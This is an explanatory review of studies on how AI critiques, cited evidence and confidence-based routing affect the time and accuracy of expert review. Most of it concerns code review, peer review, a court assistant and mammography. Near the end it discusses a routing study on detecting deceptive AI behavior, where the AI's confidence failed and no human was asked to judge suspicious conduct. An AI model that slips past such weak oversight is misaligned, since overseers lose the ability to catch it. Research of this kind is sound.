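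Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, which was wrong by about 40 percentage points. Experts in economics and machine learning also predicted savings, of 39% and 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones even though they misjudged AI's effect.

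Screen recordings suggest that when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Because most of the measured time went to other work, the trial gives little evidence about how an assistant affects a reviewer's speed. It also didn't measure the time colleagues spent reviewing the finished changes.

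Becker and colleagues relied on the projects' own strict reviews and did not audit the finished work for errors. Mistakes were rare after those reviews. In METR's public data, Lijo found that developers spent 14.9 minutes fixing each change after review when they could use AI, compared with 9.7 minutes when they could not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the trial did not settle whether AI saves developers time. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less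 to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

The true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where it helped most. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

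The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In the forum post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks because they might have had to do them without AI.

METR has since tried designs that let all participants keep using AI. Its pilot comparing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 also kept participants from choosing convenient tasks, but it can't show how much time AI saves compared with working without it.

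METR (2026) also estimated time savings from 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer, and METR divided that by the time the staff member had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats them as a soft upper limit, partly because people use AI for optional jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The method counts working time only in ten-minute windows in which the person typed a message to the agent. It would therefore miss most of a half hour spent reading the agent's code without sending a message, which makes it poorly suited to measuring review.

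### What people report about their own savings

People who use AI at work usually say that it saves them a lot of time. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR knows of only one study that measured both felt and actual speed in the same people, its own earlier trial of 16 developers, which found a 40-point gap between the two. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about this gap. The trial was small and its tools are now old, so the gap can't serve as a correction for today's surveys.

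People can also feel that AI has reduced their workload without working fewer hours. *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers. Of those who used AI, 51% said it had reduced their workload, but 35% said they worked fewer hours and 55% said they worked the same hours as before.

An average can also hide large differences between workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 38,375 US adults in which the 9% of workers who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

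Some surveys measure the time that using AI takes up. SUCCESS's *Is AI ‘Botsitting’ Eating the Time AI Was Supposed to Save?* (2026) describes research on "botsitting", which covers giving an AI tool context, checking its output and fixing its mistakes, so hours of botsitting overstate the time spent on checking alone. Low figures for checking can also mean that people are skipping it. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, found that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. These employees should have spent some of the time they think they saved on checking.

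Records from software tools don't depend on people's memory and can cover errors as well as time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Individual developers' gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains. This pattern is consistent with AI moving work from authors to reviewers and letting more errors through. But the data have no comparison group, and teams that adopted AI may have changed in other ways.

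### What each kind of study can show

Surveys are cheap, reach many occupations, and are a reasonable way to find out whether people like a tool. But they can't measure how many errors people miss, because respondents can't report errors they didn't notice.

A randomized trial that times reviewers shows whether AI changed how long they take. Unless someone also checks their work for missed errors, the trial can't distinguish a better reviewer from a careless one. It also needs people who are willing to work without AI, and METR found that such people are becoming scarce.

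Researchers can count missed errors exactly if they plant the errors themselves. They can also vary how often errors occur and what reviewers believe about the AI. Lijo did this with AI reviewers, which checked short financial briefs that contained either one planted wrong figure or none. Each reviewer could look up as many as nine lines in the original filings, and was told that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. When 30% of the drafts were wrong and the reviewers knew it, they missed no errors. When Lijo told them that the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewers worked faster and missed more errors, as the model predicts. The formula recommends adjusting effort gradually, but nearly all of them checked either everything or nothing. The experiment used one AI model as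 the reviewer and is not evidence about how people behave.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Lijo's reviewers caught 89% of the figures taken from the wrong company but 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. The wrong-company figures left an obvious duplicate in the draft. Experimenters also tend to plant errors often, to get enough data, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

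A blind audit after review is the only one of these designs that counts the real errors left in finished work. Auditors miss errors too, but if they miss the same share in both groups, the audit understates any difference between them but does not create a false one. The main obstacle is the expert time required. To detect a rise in missed errors from 5% to 8% with the usual statistical safeguards, researchers would have to audit about 1,050 pieces of work from each group. At the 109 minutes that OpenAI's graders took per judgment, that is about 3,800 expert hours. Harder tasks take longer to audit, and auditors are likely to miss more of the errors in them.

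Comparing the overall quality of finished work is cheaper. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's professional tasks to compare experts working with and without AI. Those with AI spent about 23% less time, and a model working alone matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did the unaided experts' work. AI help thus seems to have improved both speed and quality. However, an AI judge made the comparisons, and in a check it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 cases. Knowing which piece is better also doesn't show how many errors either one contains, so these comparisons can't provide a break-even cost.

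### How the choice of average can reverse a result

Even when the times are accurate, researchers can average them in ways that lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 20 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 70. The total falls from 110 minutes to 90, a saving of 18%. But the geometric mean of the two time ratios (2.0 and 0.7), which counts both tasks equally, is 1.18, so the typical task takes 18% longer. A team with a fixed number of expert hours should use the total, because long tasks take up most of those hours.

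METR's 19% is a geometric mean, the second kind of figure. Lijo reanalyzed the same 246 tasks and found that total time rose by 24%. Without adjusting for task difficulty, the rise was 34%, because the coin flips happened to assign slightly longer tasks to the AI group. In the second trial, the returning developers saved 18% by METR's method and 25% in total time. These choices greatly affect the size of METR's results but not their sign.

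An average can't show how often AI helped, because developers did each task only once, either with AI or without, and nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the data from the first trial are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

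## AI critiques and cited evidence shown to the reviewer

Reviewers spend much of their time searching for things, such as a fault in the code or the page of a file that settles a question. An AI assistant can write a critique that names a suspected fault, which the reviewer then tests, or cite evidence by opening the file at the relevant passage, which the reviewer reads before deciding. Both kinds of help replace searching with checking, so they save time only when checking is quicker.

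### The time balance of a critique

Suppose an assistant reads the change to the email program and warns that a message without a subject line will crash the program. The reviewer reads the warning, opens the lines it mentions, works out when the crash would happen, and perhaps runs the program on such a message. The reviewer no longer has to search for this fault but has to spend time testing the claim. The reviewer also still has to understand what the change is for and why the code works as it does.

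If the assistant writes n critiques and each takes t minutes to test, the net saving is

search time avoided − n·t

False alarms count toward n, and they can take longer to test than real faults. One crash proves that a fault is real, but to dismiss a false claim the reviewer has to understand why the code is sound. Suppose an assistant writes ten critiques. Six are right and take two minutes each to test, and four are wrong and take eight minutes each. Testing them all takes 44 minutes, 32 of which go to false alarms. Developers had this problem before language models, with tools that scan code for security holes. The literature review *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) found that over two-thirds of the papers it covered reported false alarms as a recurring complaint. A developer can spend hours investigating a warning before finding that nothing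 was wrong.

Lijo's search model gives a rough estimate of the search time an assistant saves. If a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find a fault, and the assistant has already caught a share r of the faults, the reviewer can stop about κ·ln(1/(1 − r)) minutes sooner without missing more faults. With κ = 20, an assistant that catches half the faults saves about 14 minutes of searching. If each critique takes the reviewer three minutes, four critiques take 12 minutes, and eight take 24, about 10 more than the search time saved. The estimate assumes that the faults the assistant misses are no harder to find than the others, and that the reviewer knows r, since a reviewer who doesn't can't safely stop early.

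### From self-critiquing models to CriticGPT

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) traces critique models to a 2022 OpenAI paper on self-critiquing models by Saunders and colleagues, who trained language models to criticize short summaries of a text. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, and larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The models also sometimes identified an answer as bad without producing a critique that explained why.

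OpenAI's next critique model, CriticGPT, reviewed code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into programs and then rated critiques of those programs. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, covered all the clear and severe problems, and contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and on how helpful it was overall. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these ratings. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time.

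A long critique that makes many claims tends to score well on the first two ratings because one of the claims is likely to identify the bug, but it can also contain more invented bugs. OpenAI could adjust this trade-off by changing how strongly the system favored longer critiques. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented ones. These results measure bugs and preferences, not review time, but longer critiques also give the reviewer more claims to test.

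Recchia and colleagues point out that most oversight studies measure only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A critic can reject a flawed solution for a reason unrelated to its real flaw. To measure whether critics identify the right flaw, the researchers collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on what is wrong in the flawed ones. A reviewer given a correct rejection with the wrong reason wastes time testing the claim, finds nothing, and may approve the work with the real fault still in it.

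OpenAI now has an AI reviewer check every change its engineers submit. According to OpenAI, the reviewer caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole code base and run the code. The company favors settings that produce fewer but more reliable comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that over 80% of developers' reactions to the comments were positive. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). Some of the other comments were probably right but unimportant, and people still had to read them.

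### False alarms when most of the work is correct

The share of false alarms depends on the quality of both the work and the critic. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter criteria. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. Even the best of the nine combinations of model and effort level accepted 45% of the wrong changes.

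Across all nine settings, the models rejected wrong changes in 205 of 495 reviews and correct ones in 27 of 315. This means 88% of the rejections were justified, but the sample contained far more wrong changes than usual. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 16.7% of the Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. In 1,000 such changes, the same error rates would produce about 69 justified rejections and 71 false alarms, so people would have to test about two rejections for each fault found. If coding models improved until only 5% of changes were wrong, there would be about four false alarms for each fault found. So as the work improves, a critic has to raise fewer false alarms to keep the expert time per fault from rising.

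The study may understate how well the critics perform, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checks. Shen and Zhang also work for Trust My Bot, whose software puts every change through an AI reviewer. Reviews by Opus, the largest model, cost only about nine cents each, so the time people spend testing the critic's findings matters more than the price of the reviews.

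*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worth its cost. As AI reviewers catch more faults, fewer remain for people to find, while a human review takes as long as before. This argument holds if AI reviewers miss very little. But Shen and colleagues tested models newer than that paper, and these missed about half or more of the wrong changes. Those changes had already passed the standard tests, so they are harder than average to catch, but they are also the ones a team most needs a reviewer to catch.

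### Code reviews with a stopwatch

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that measured both review time and the faults found. The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developers worked unaided. In another third, they started from critiques by GPT-4. In the rest, they started from critiques written by the researchers, which named every planted fault and were presented as the work of an AI.

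| | Unaided | GPT-4 critiques | Perfect critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Median review time | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that critiques slow reviewers down, but it also gives no sign that they save time. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers spent whatever time the critiques saved on reading, understanding and double-checking them. GPT-4's critiques named 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers who received them found hardly any more than that. These developers mostly looked at the places the critiques flagged, and together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided developers.

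Developers who were given perfect critiques didn't finish sooner, but they found twice as many faults. They may have taken as long because they could not know that the list was complete. In Lijo's model, someone who finds half the faults in 42 minutes needs about three hours to find 95% of them. By that estimate, perfect critiques would have cut the expert time needed to reach the same accuracy by roughly two-thirds. GPT-4 is an old model, and today's AI critiques are probably better than its critiques but less than perfect.

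Companies have reported much larger savings, but they measured them differently. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment at the Indian healthcare company Tata 1mg. An AI tool reviewed a third of the pull requests, and the rest were split between two control groups without the tool. The median review took 0.41 hours with the tool and 0.76 and 0.78 hours in the control groups. The averages were 198 hours with the tool and 240 and 278 hours without it. These averages are so long because they mostly count time when the change was waiting for someone. The control groups also differed from each other by 16%, though the company treated them alike, and the AI group was only 17% faster than the nearer of them. The tool may well have shortened the wait, since developers got their first comments immediately. We don't know how many hours the reviewers worked or how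 many faults they missed.

A much larger study, Xu, Medappa and Tunc's *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), used GitHub's 2025 introduction of an AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer. It followed 689 maintainers (the people who decide what enters an open-source project) who began using the tool and 1,902 who did not. Among changes of average size, those that Copilot had reviewed were merged into the project at a rate about 16% higher than the others. This result also reflects elapsed time, and the maintainers chose whether to adopt the tool.

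Maintainers' workload still grew after adoption, as they reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group, but submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Copilot-reviewed changes from these accounts also took longer to get accepted than changes without Copilot review. Quick AI feedback seems to have encouraged more submissions, so total review hours could rise even if each review took less time.

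Review times can also fall because people stop reviewing properly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Each reviewer ended up handling about twice as many pull requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

Most developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues thought AI had sped up their reviewing, but 28% said AI feedback was hard or slow to verify at least half the time, and 54% said it missed important issues at least that often. One developer avoided running AI on colleagues' changes because they would then be responsible for verifying everything it came up with.

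The developers' top-rated remedy was to have the author or an AI tool check the change before a human reviewer sees it. The author then tests the critiques. If the author is a person, this mostly shifts the work from one expert to another. But if an AI agent wrote the code, it can test many of the critiques by running the program, which takes no expert time.

### AI feedback on peer reviews

Scientific conferences have run the largest randomized trials of AI help for expert reviewers. At ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, an AI system sent comments on 18,946 randomly chosen peer reviews about an hour after reviewers submitted them. The system was designed to point out vague criticisms, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks in the reviews, not to find new faults in the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that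 26.6% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found them more informative. Because the comments came after the reviews were finished, they could improve the reviews but not reduce the time reviewers spent, and acting on them took extra time.

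ICML 2026, a conference with over 24,000 papers, randomly assigned some of its reviewers to a policy that allowed limited help from AI or to one that banned it. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found almost no difference in decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, though reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer where AI was allowed, which adds to the time authors and editors spend reading them. The comparison probably understates any effect, because 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI anyway.

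AI critiques of the papers themselves could make the review take even longer if they raise points the reviewer would not have considered. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a study in which only 31% to 39% of GPT-4's points overlapped with those of human reviewers.

### How cited evidence saves time

To check a critique, the reviewer has to establish whether something is wrong. A citation usually supports a narrower claim, such as "the last payment was on December 4, 2022", and links to the page that gives the date. The reviewer opens the page, reads the highlighted sentence and the text around it, and decides whether it supports the claim. This saves the time of searching the file and adds a few seconds of reading per citation.

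Citations work less well for claims that something is missing. If the assistant reports that no document mentions the payment date, it has no passage to show, and the reviewer has to search the file or trust the assistant. A quotation can also be accurate but misleading, such as when a later page corrects it. The reviewer may also accept the verdict without opening the link. Google DeepMind's comparison of assistance formats found that people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw evidence without the AI's verdict.

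### The Stanford trial of a court assistant

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial of cited evidence, using an assistant that Stanford researchers built with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Companies that buy old debts sue the people who owe them, and only 6% of those people respond. When someone doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which it wins without a trial if its documents meet the legal requirements. Court staff have to check those documents, which average about 55 pages per case.

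For each requirement, the assistant retrieves the pages most likely to matter and copies out the relevant quotations and tables. A program searches the original file for each quotation and discards any it can't find. The model, GPT-4.1, then writes its recommendation, with links to the remaining passages. Invented quotations therefore rarely reach the reviewer, which removes one kind of false alarm without using any human time.

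In the trial, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with a limit of ten minutes per case, after 80 minutes of training. Half of the reviews were done with the assistant and half without it, and the students didn't know about the other condition. Worledge and colleagues used the majority verdict of three trained annotators as the correct answer.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement (a gain of 5.3 percentage points) and 25.9% faster. The results varied widely by requirement. In the table, a dagger marks the statistically significant differences.

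| What the student had to check | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with assistant | Fewer errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the suit came in time | 78% | 88% | 47%† | 34%† |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62%† | 30%† |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48%† | 31%† |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 60% | 7% |
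| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 57% | 30%† |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24%† |

The assistant saved the most time where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. Proof of agreement is usually in one place, so students had little searching to avoid. To check the chain of owners, a student has to reason about who sold the debt to whom, and a link to the right page helps with only part of that. An earlier trial that Worledge and colleagues cite also found that highlighted passages saved law students time, while summaries did not.

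Wrongly rejecting a sound case also lowers accuracy here, so higher accuracy does not necessarily mean fewer missed defects. The published rates imply that unaided students missed 22 of 89 defects and assisted students missed 14. Six of the eight extra catches were on whether the request matched the complaint, the requirement with the smallest gain in accuracy. Assisted students caught 17 of 18 defects there, compared with 11 for unaided students, but also rejected more sound cases. On the debtor's address, assisted students missed one more defect than the unaided group. Most of the accuracy gain on the other requirements came from fewer wrong rejections. Assisted students accepted some wrong recommendations that they would probably have avoided on their own, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

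### Four minutes or fourteen

The time the assistant would save a court depends on how long a review takes now. Based on the number of requests and the attorney hours available, the court's attorneys spend an estimated four minutes or so on a case. The annotators who established the correct answers took 14.1 minutes. The students fall in between. They saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, or 25.9%, which implies that they needed about 49 seconds without the assistant and 37 with it. For a case with seven requirements, that is about 5.8 minutes without the assistant and 4.3 with it.

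The assisted students were slightly slower than the court is now. The court reviews up to 30,000 of these requests a year, which takes about 2,000 hours at four minutes each. The same work would take about 2,100 hours at the assisted students' pace, 2,900 at the unaided students' pace, and 7,000 at the annotators' pace. The assistant saves hundreds of hours compared with careful unaided review, but it wouldn't save the court time because the court's current reviews aren't careful.

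The court's speed leads it to miss errors. In a sample of 92 requests, it had rejected none, though Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. In the trial, assisted students rejected nine of 11 such cases and unaided students rejected eight. A court that adopted the assistant might therefore make better decisions without spending fewer hours. That would still be a saving compared with reaching the same accuracy unaided, but it would not show up in the court's budget.

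The trial doesn't show how the court's own staff would do with AI help. They know these cases far better than students do, so the help may save them less searching. The students also worked from an explicit checklist, which may have improved even the unaided reviews. If the court kept its four-minute pace, reviewers with and without AI help might both use all of the time, and the only benefit would be better accuracy, not faster review. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

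### Longer documents and larger changes

Longer work raises both sides of the time balance for critiques. κ grows because a fault is harder to find in a larger program, and n grows because the critic has more to comment on. If both double, the saving in minutes doubles and the percentage saved stays the same. The percentage changes only if, in longer work, the critic catches a different share of the faults, raises false alarms at a different rate, or makes claims that take longer to test. Testing seems likely to take longer when the critic claims that two distant parts of a program conflict, because the reviewer has to understand both.

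Evidence from code review suggests that the time saved by AI shrinks as changes grow. Xu and colleagues found that each doubling of the lines added cut Copilot's speed advantage by about 2%. At that rate, the advantage would disappear only for changes about 130 times the average size. Khare and colleagues found a sharper but much noisier decline. For changes of up to 50 lines, review time per line was 41% to 44% lower with the tool. For changes of 201 to 500 lines, it was 8% lower than in one control group and twice as high as in the other. Only 72 changes were that large, and the analysis excluded the largest quarter of all changes.

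Neither study shows how working time grows with the length of the code. At Tata 1mg, the number of lines had almost no correlation with review time (between 0.004 and 0.095), presumably because most of that time was waiting. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues did measure working time, but its programs had at most 528 lines.

Authors may also respond by changing what they submit. After maintainers adopted Copilot Reviewer, human-written changes added about 14% fewer lines. Smaller changes are quicker to review, but the same project then needs more reviews, and someone still has to check that the pieces work together.

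Cited evidence should save more time on long documents, because finding a date takes longer in 500 pages than in 50, while reading the cited sentence takes a few seconds in either case. The court trial is consistent with this. Savings were 30% to 34% for facts scattered over many pages and only 7% for proof that is usually in one place. But Worledge and colleagues compared savings across requirements and did not compare short files with long ones. In a longer file, the assistant also has more chances to overlook the right page, and a reviewer has more pages to search to confirm that a document is missing.

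## Letting AI decide the clear cases and sending the rest to people

Critiques and citations can shorten a review, but a person still has to review every piece of work. Routing removes the need for a person to review some of it. An AI judge gives each case a verdict and a confidence level. If the confidence is above a threshold set by the operator, the verdict stands; otherwise, the case goes to a person. Nobody has to read the cases the AI decides, so routing also saves the time that reviewers, even with critiques, spend working out what a piece of work is for.

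### The share sent and the time per case

If s is the share of cases sent to people and t is the average time a person spends on each of those cases, the average expert time per judgment is

s·t

When the AI decides the easy cases, s falls but t rises, because the cases left for people take longer. Suppose 90 of 100 cases take five minutes each to judge and the other ten take 30. Reviewing them all takes an average of 7.5 minutes per case. If the AI decides the 90 quick ones, s falls to 10% but t rises to 30 minutes, so the average across all 100 cases is three minutes. The reviewers see 90% fewer cases but save only 60% of their time.

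The accuracy of the whole system is also an average:

(1 − s)·A + s·H

A is the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and H is people's accuracy on the cases they receive. Routing beats the AI alone only if people are more accurate than the AI on the cases it doubts. They may not be, since those cases are often hard for people too. The AI's confidence also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. An uncalibrated score can still pick out the doubtful cases if lower scores go with more errors, but the operator can't tell from the scores how many errors a given threshold lets through.

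### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Three trained raters had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. The AI judge ran 50 times on each sentence. In each run, it split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

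The human judges were members of the public recruited online, not experts. With a threshold of 62%, the AI judged 1,638 sentences itself and sent 280 to the human judges.

| Who judged | Accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone (majority verdict) | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| Routing, people unaided | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Routing, people shown the AI's evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

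People did worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences where the AI was less confident, so sending those sentences to people worked better than using either alone. The 89.3% may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to test it. The further gain to 91.3% may be partly due to practice, since the raters who saw the evidence included people from earlier rounds.

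The published work rates give a rough idea of the time saved. Unaided raters judged 25.2 sentences an hour, so one rating of all 1,918 would take about 76 hours. Raters who were shown evidence judged the doubtful sentences at 14.8 an hour, so one rating of those 280 would take about 19 hours. That is 25% of the time for 15% of the sentences. The slower pace may not be due only to harder sentences, because raters in a later round that covered the full set averaged only 13 an hour, and most of them had AI help.

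Majority verdicts also require several ratings per sentence. Rating each doubtful sentence once, with evidence, would correct a net total of about 41 of the AI's verdicts and take less than half an hour per correction. Rating each one about five times would raise the net total to about 67 corrections but take about 95 hours in all, so each of the 26 extra corrections would take almost three hours.

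### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues also compared ten ways of presenting the doubtful sentences, with about 72 raters for each. One group worked unaided. The others saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence, or two AI write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts. Only the combination of search results and selected quotations made raters significantly more accurate than the unaided group. The table compares this combination with a format that showed everything except the AI's confidence.

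| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning showed *over-reliance*, meaning they accepted wrong advice when they would have done better alone. A bonus for accuracy did not fix this. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a good source can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

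Every form of help made raters slower. Seeing only search results slowed them most, and quotations also added a lot of time, possibly because raters opened the linked pages. All of the time saved in this study therefore came from sending people fewer cases. Assistance reduced that saving but improved accuracy.

The benefit of assistance also disappeared as raters gained experience. In the final round, unaided raters got 74.1% of the doubtful sentences right, and showing them quotations no longer improved their accuracy significantly. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. Routing still worked: overall accuracy was 90.3% when practiced raters worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw the evidence. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore do little for the experts who judge specialized work.

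### A follow-up on more varied questions

A 2026 follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, found almost no gain from routing. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behavior. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the people were again members of the public. This time the researchers set the thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another.

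On the 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, the majority verdict of people was right 49.9% of the time, and the best routing method was right 69.3% of the time. The gain over the AI alone was about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of all questions, so a perfect router would have reached about 78%.

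The follow-up met neither condition for routing. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On the 122 test questions chosen for low AI confidence, people's majority verdicts were right 35.2% of the time, slightly less often than the AI's 37.7%. The routing methods left 93% to 99% of all questions to the AI, so they used very little human time, but the result was barely different from having no reviewers.

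Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised individual accuracy on those low-confidence questions from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came on questions the AI had already answered correctly, and that part of the gain adds nothing to a system that could have used the AI's answer. Specialists might well do better, since some of the questions need graduate-level science, but each case sent to them would take up their time.

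### Longer work has fewer clear cases

If review time doubled every six months along with task length, cutting it to a quarter, as the fact-checking figures suggest is possible, would offset a year of growth. The court assistant's 26% saving would offset less than three months. But the share of cases sent to people is unlikely to stay at 15% as the work gets longer.

The fact-checkers judged single sentences. The AI was confident about roughly 85% of them, so if its confidence in each sentence were independent of the others, it would be confident about every sentence in only 21% of ten-sentence answers. A router that treats each answer as one case would send the other 79% to people. Sending only the uncertain sentences would limit human review to about 15% of sentences, but then nobody would check whether the sentences conflict or the answer as a whole is misleading.

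Xu and colleagues tried a version of this. GPT-5-mini divided each low-confidence question into about nine subtasks, and people handled the roughly one-fifth it was least confident about. This helped on questions that split into independent parts, such as factual searches. On the deception tasks, the combined answers were wrong every time. The AI had made subtasks from the topics of the conversations, such as gardening advice, but none for judging whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people were never asked to judge that.

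### How much review a reliability target requires

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test to find how many cases people must review for an organization's work to meet its reliability target. The test runs an AI agent on sample cases, finds the review policy that meets the target with the least human review, then freezes that policy and checks it on new cases. They applied it to 16 agents and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

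Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. If each review took equally long, GPT-5.4 would need about a third more expert time. Since the two models were almost equally accurate alone, the difference must come mainly from how well their stated confidence predicted their mistakes.

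The share of cases that people must review also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If the AI is right on half of its doubtful cases, reviewers who get 90% of them right add 40 correct verdicts per 100 cases. Reviewers who get 80% right add only 30, so they must review a third more cases for the same gain. Harder work could therefore raise both factors of s·t, because reviewers would take longer on each case and would make more mistakes, so they would have to review more cases to reach the same target.

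### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for routing in real use comes from breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's program. In the MASAI trial, which randomized almost 106,000 women, an AI system scored each exam for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that low- and intermediate-risk exams went to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

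*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of exams went to a single reader. That averages about 1.1 readings per exam instead of two, or 45% fewer. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a similar cut in reading workload, 44.2%, so its figure seems to count readings. If so, it doesn't include any change in how long each reading took. Because a radiologist still read every exam, the number of readings could not have fallen by more than 50%.

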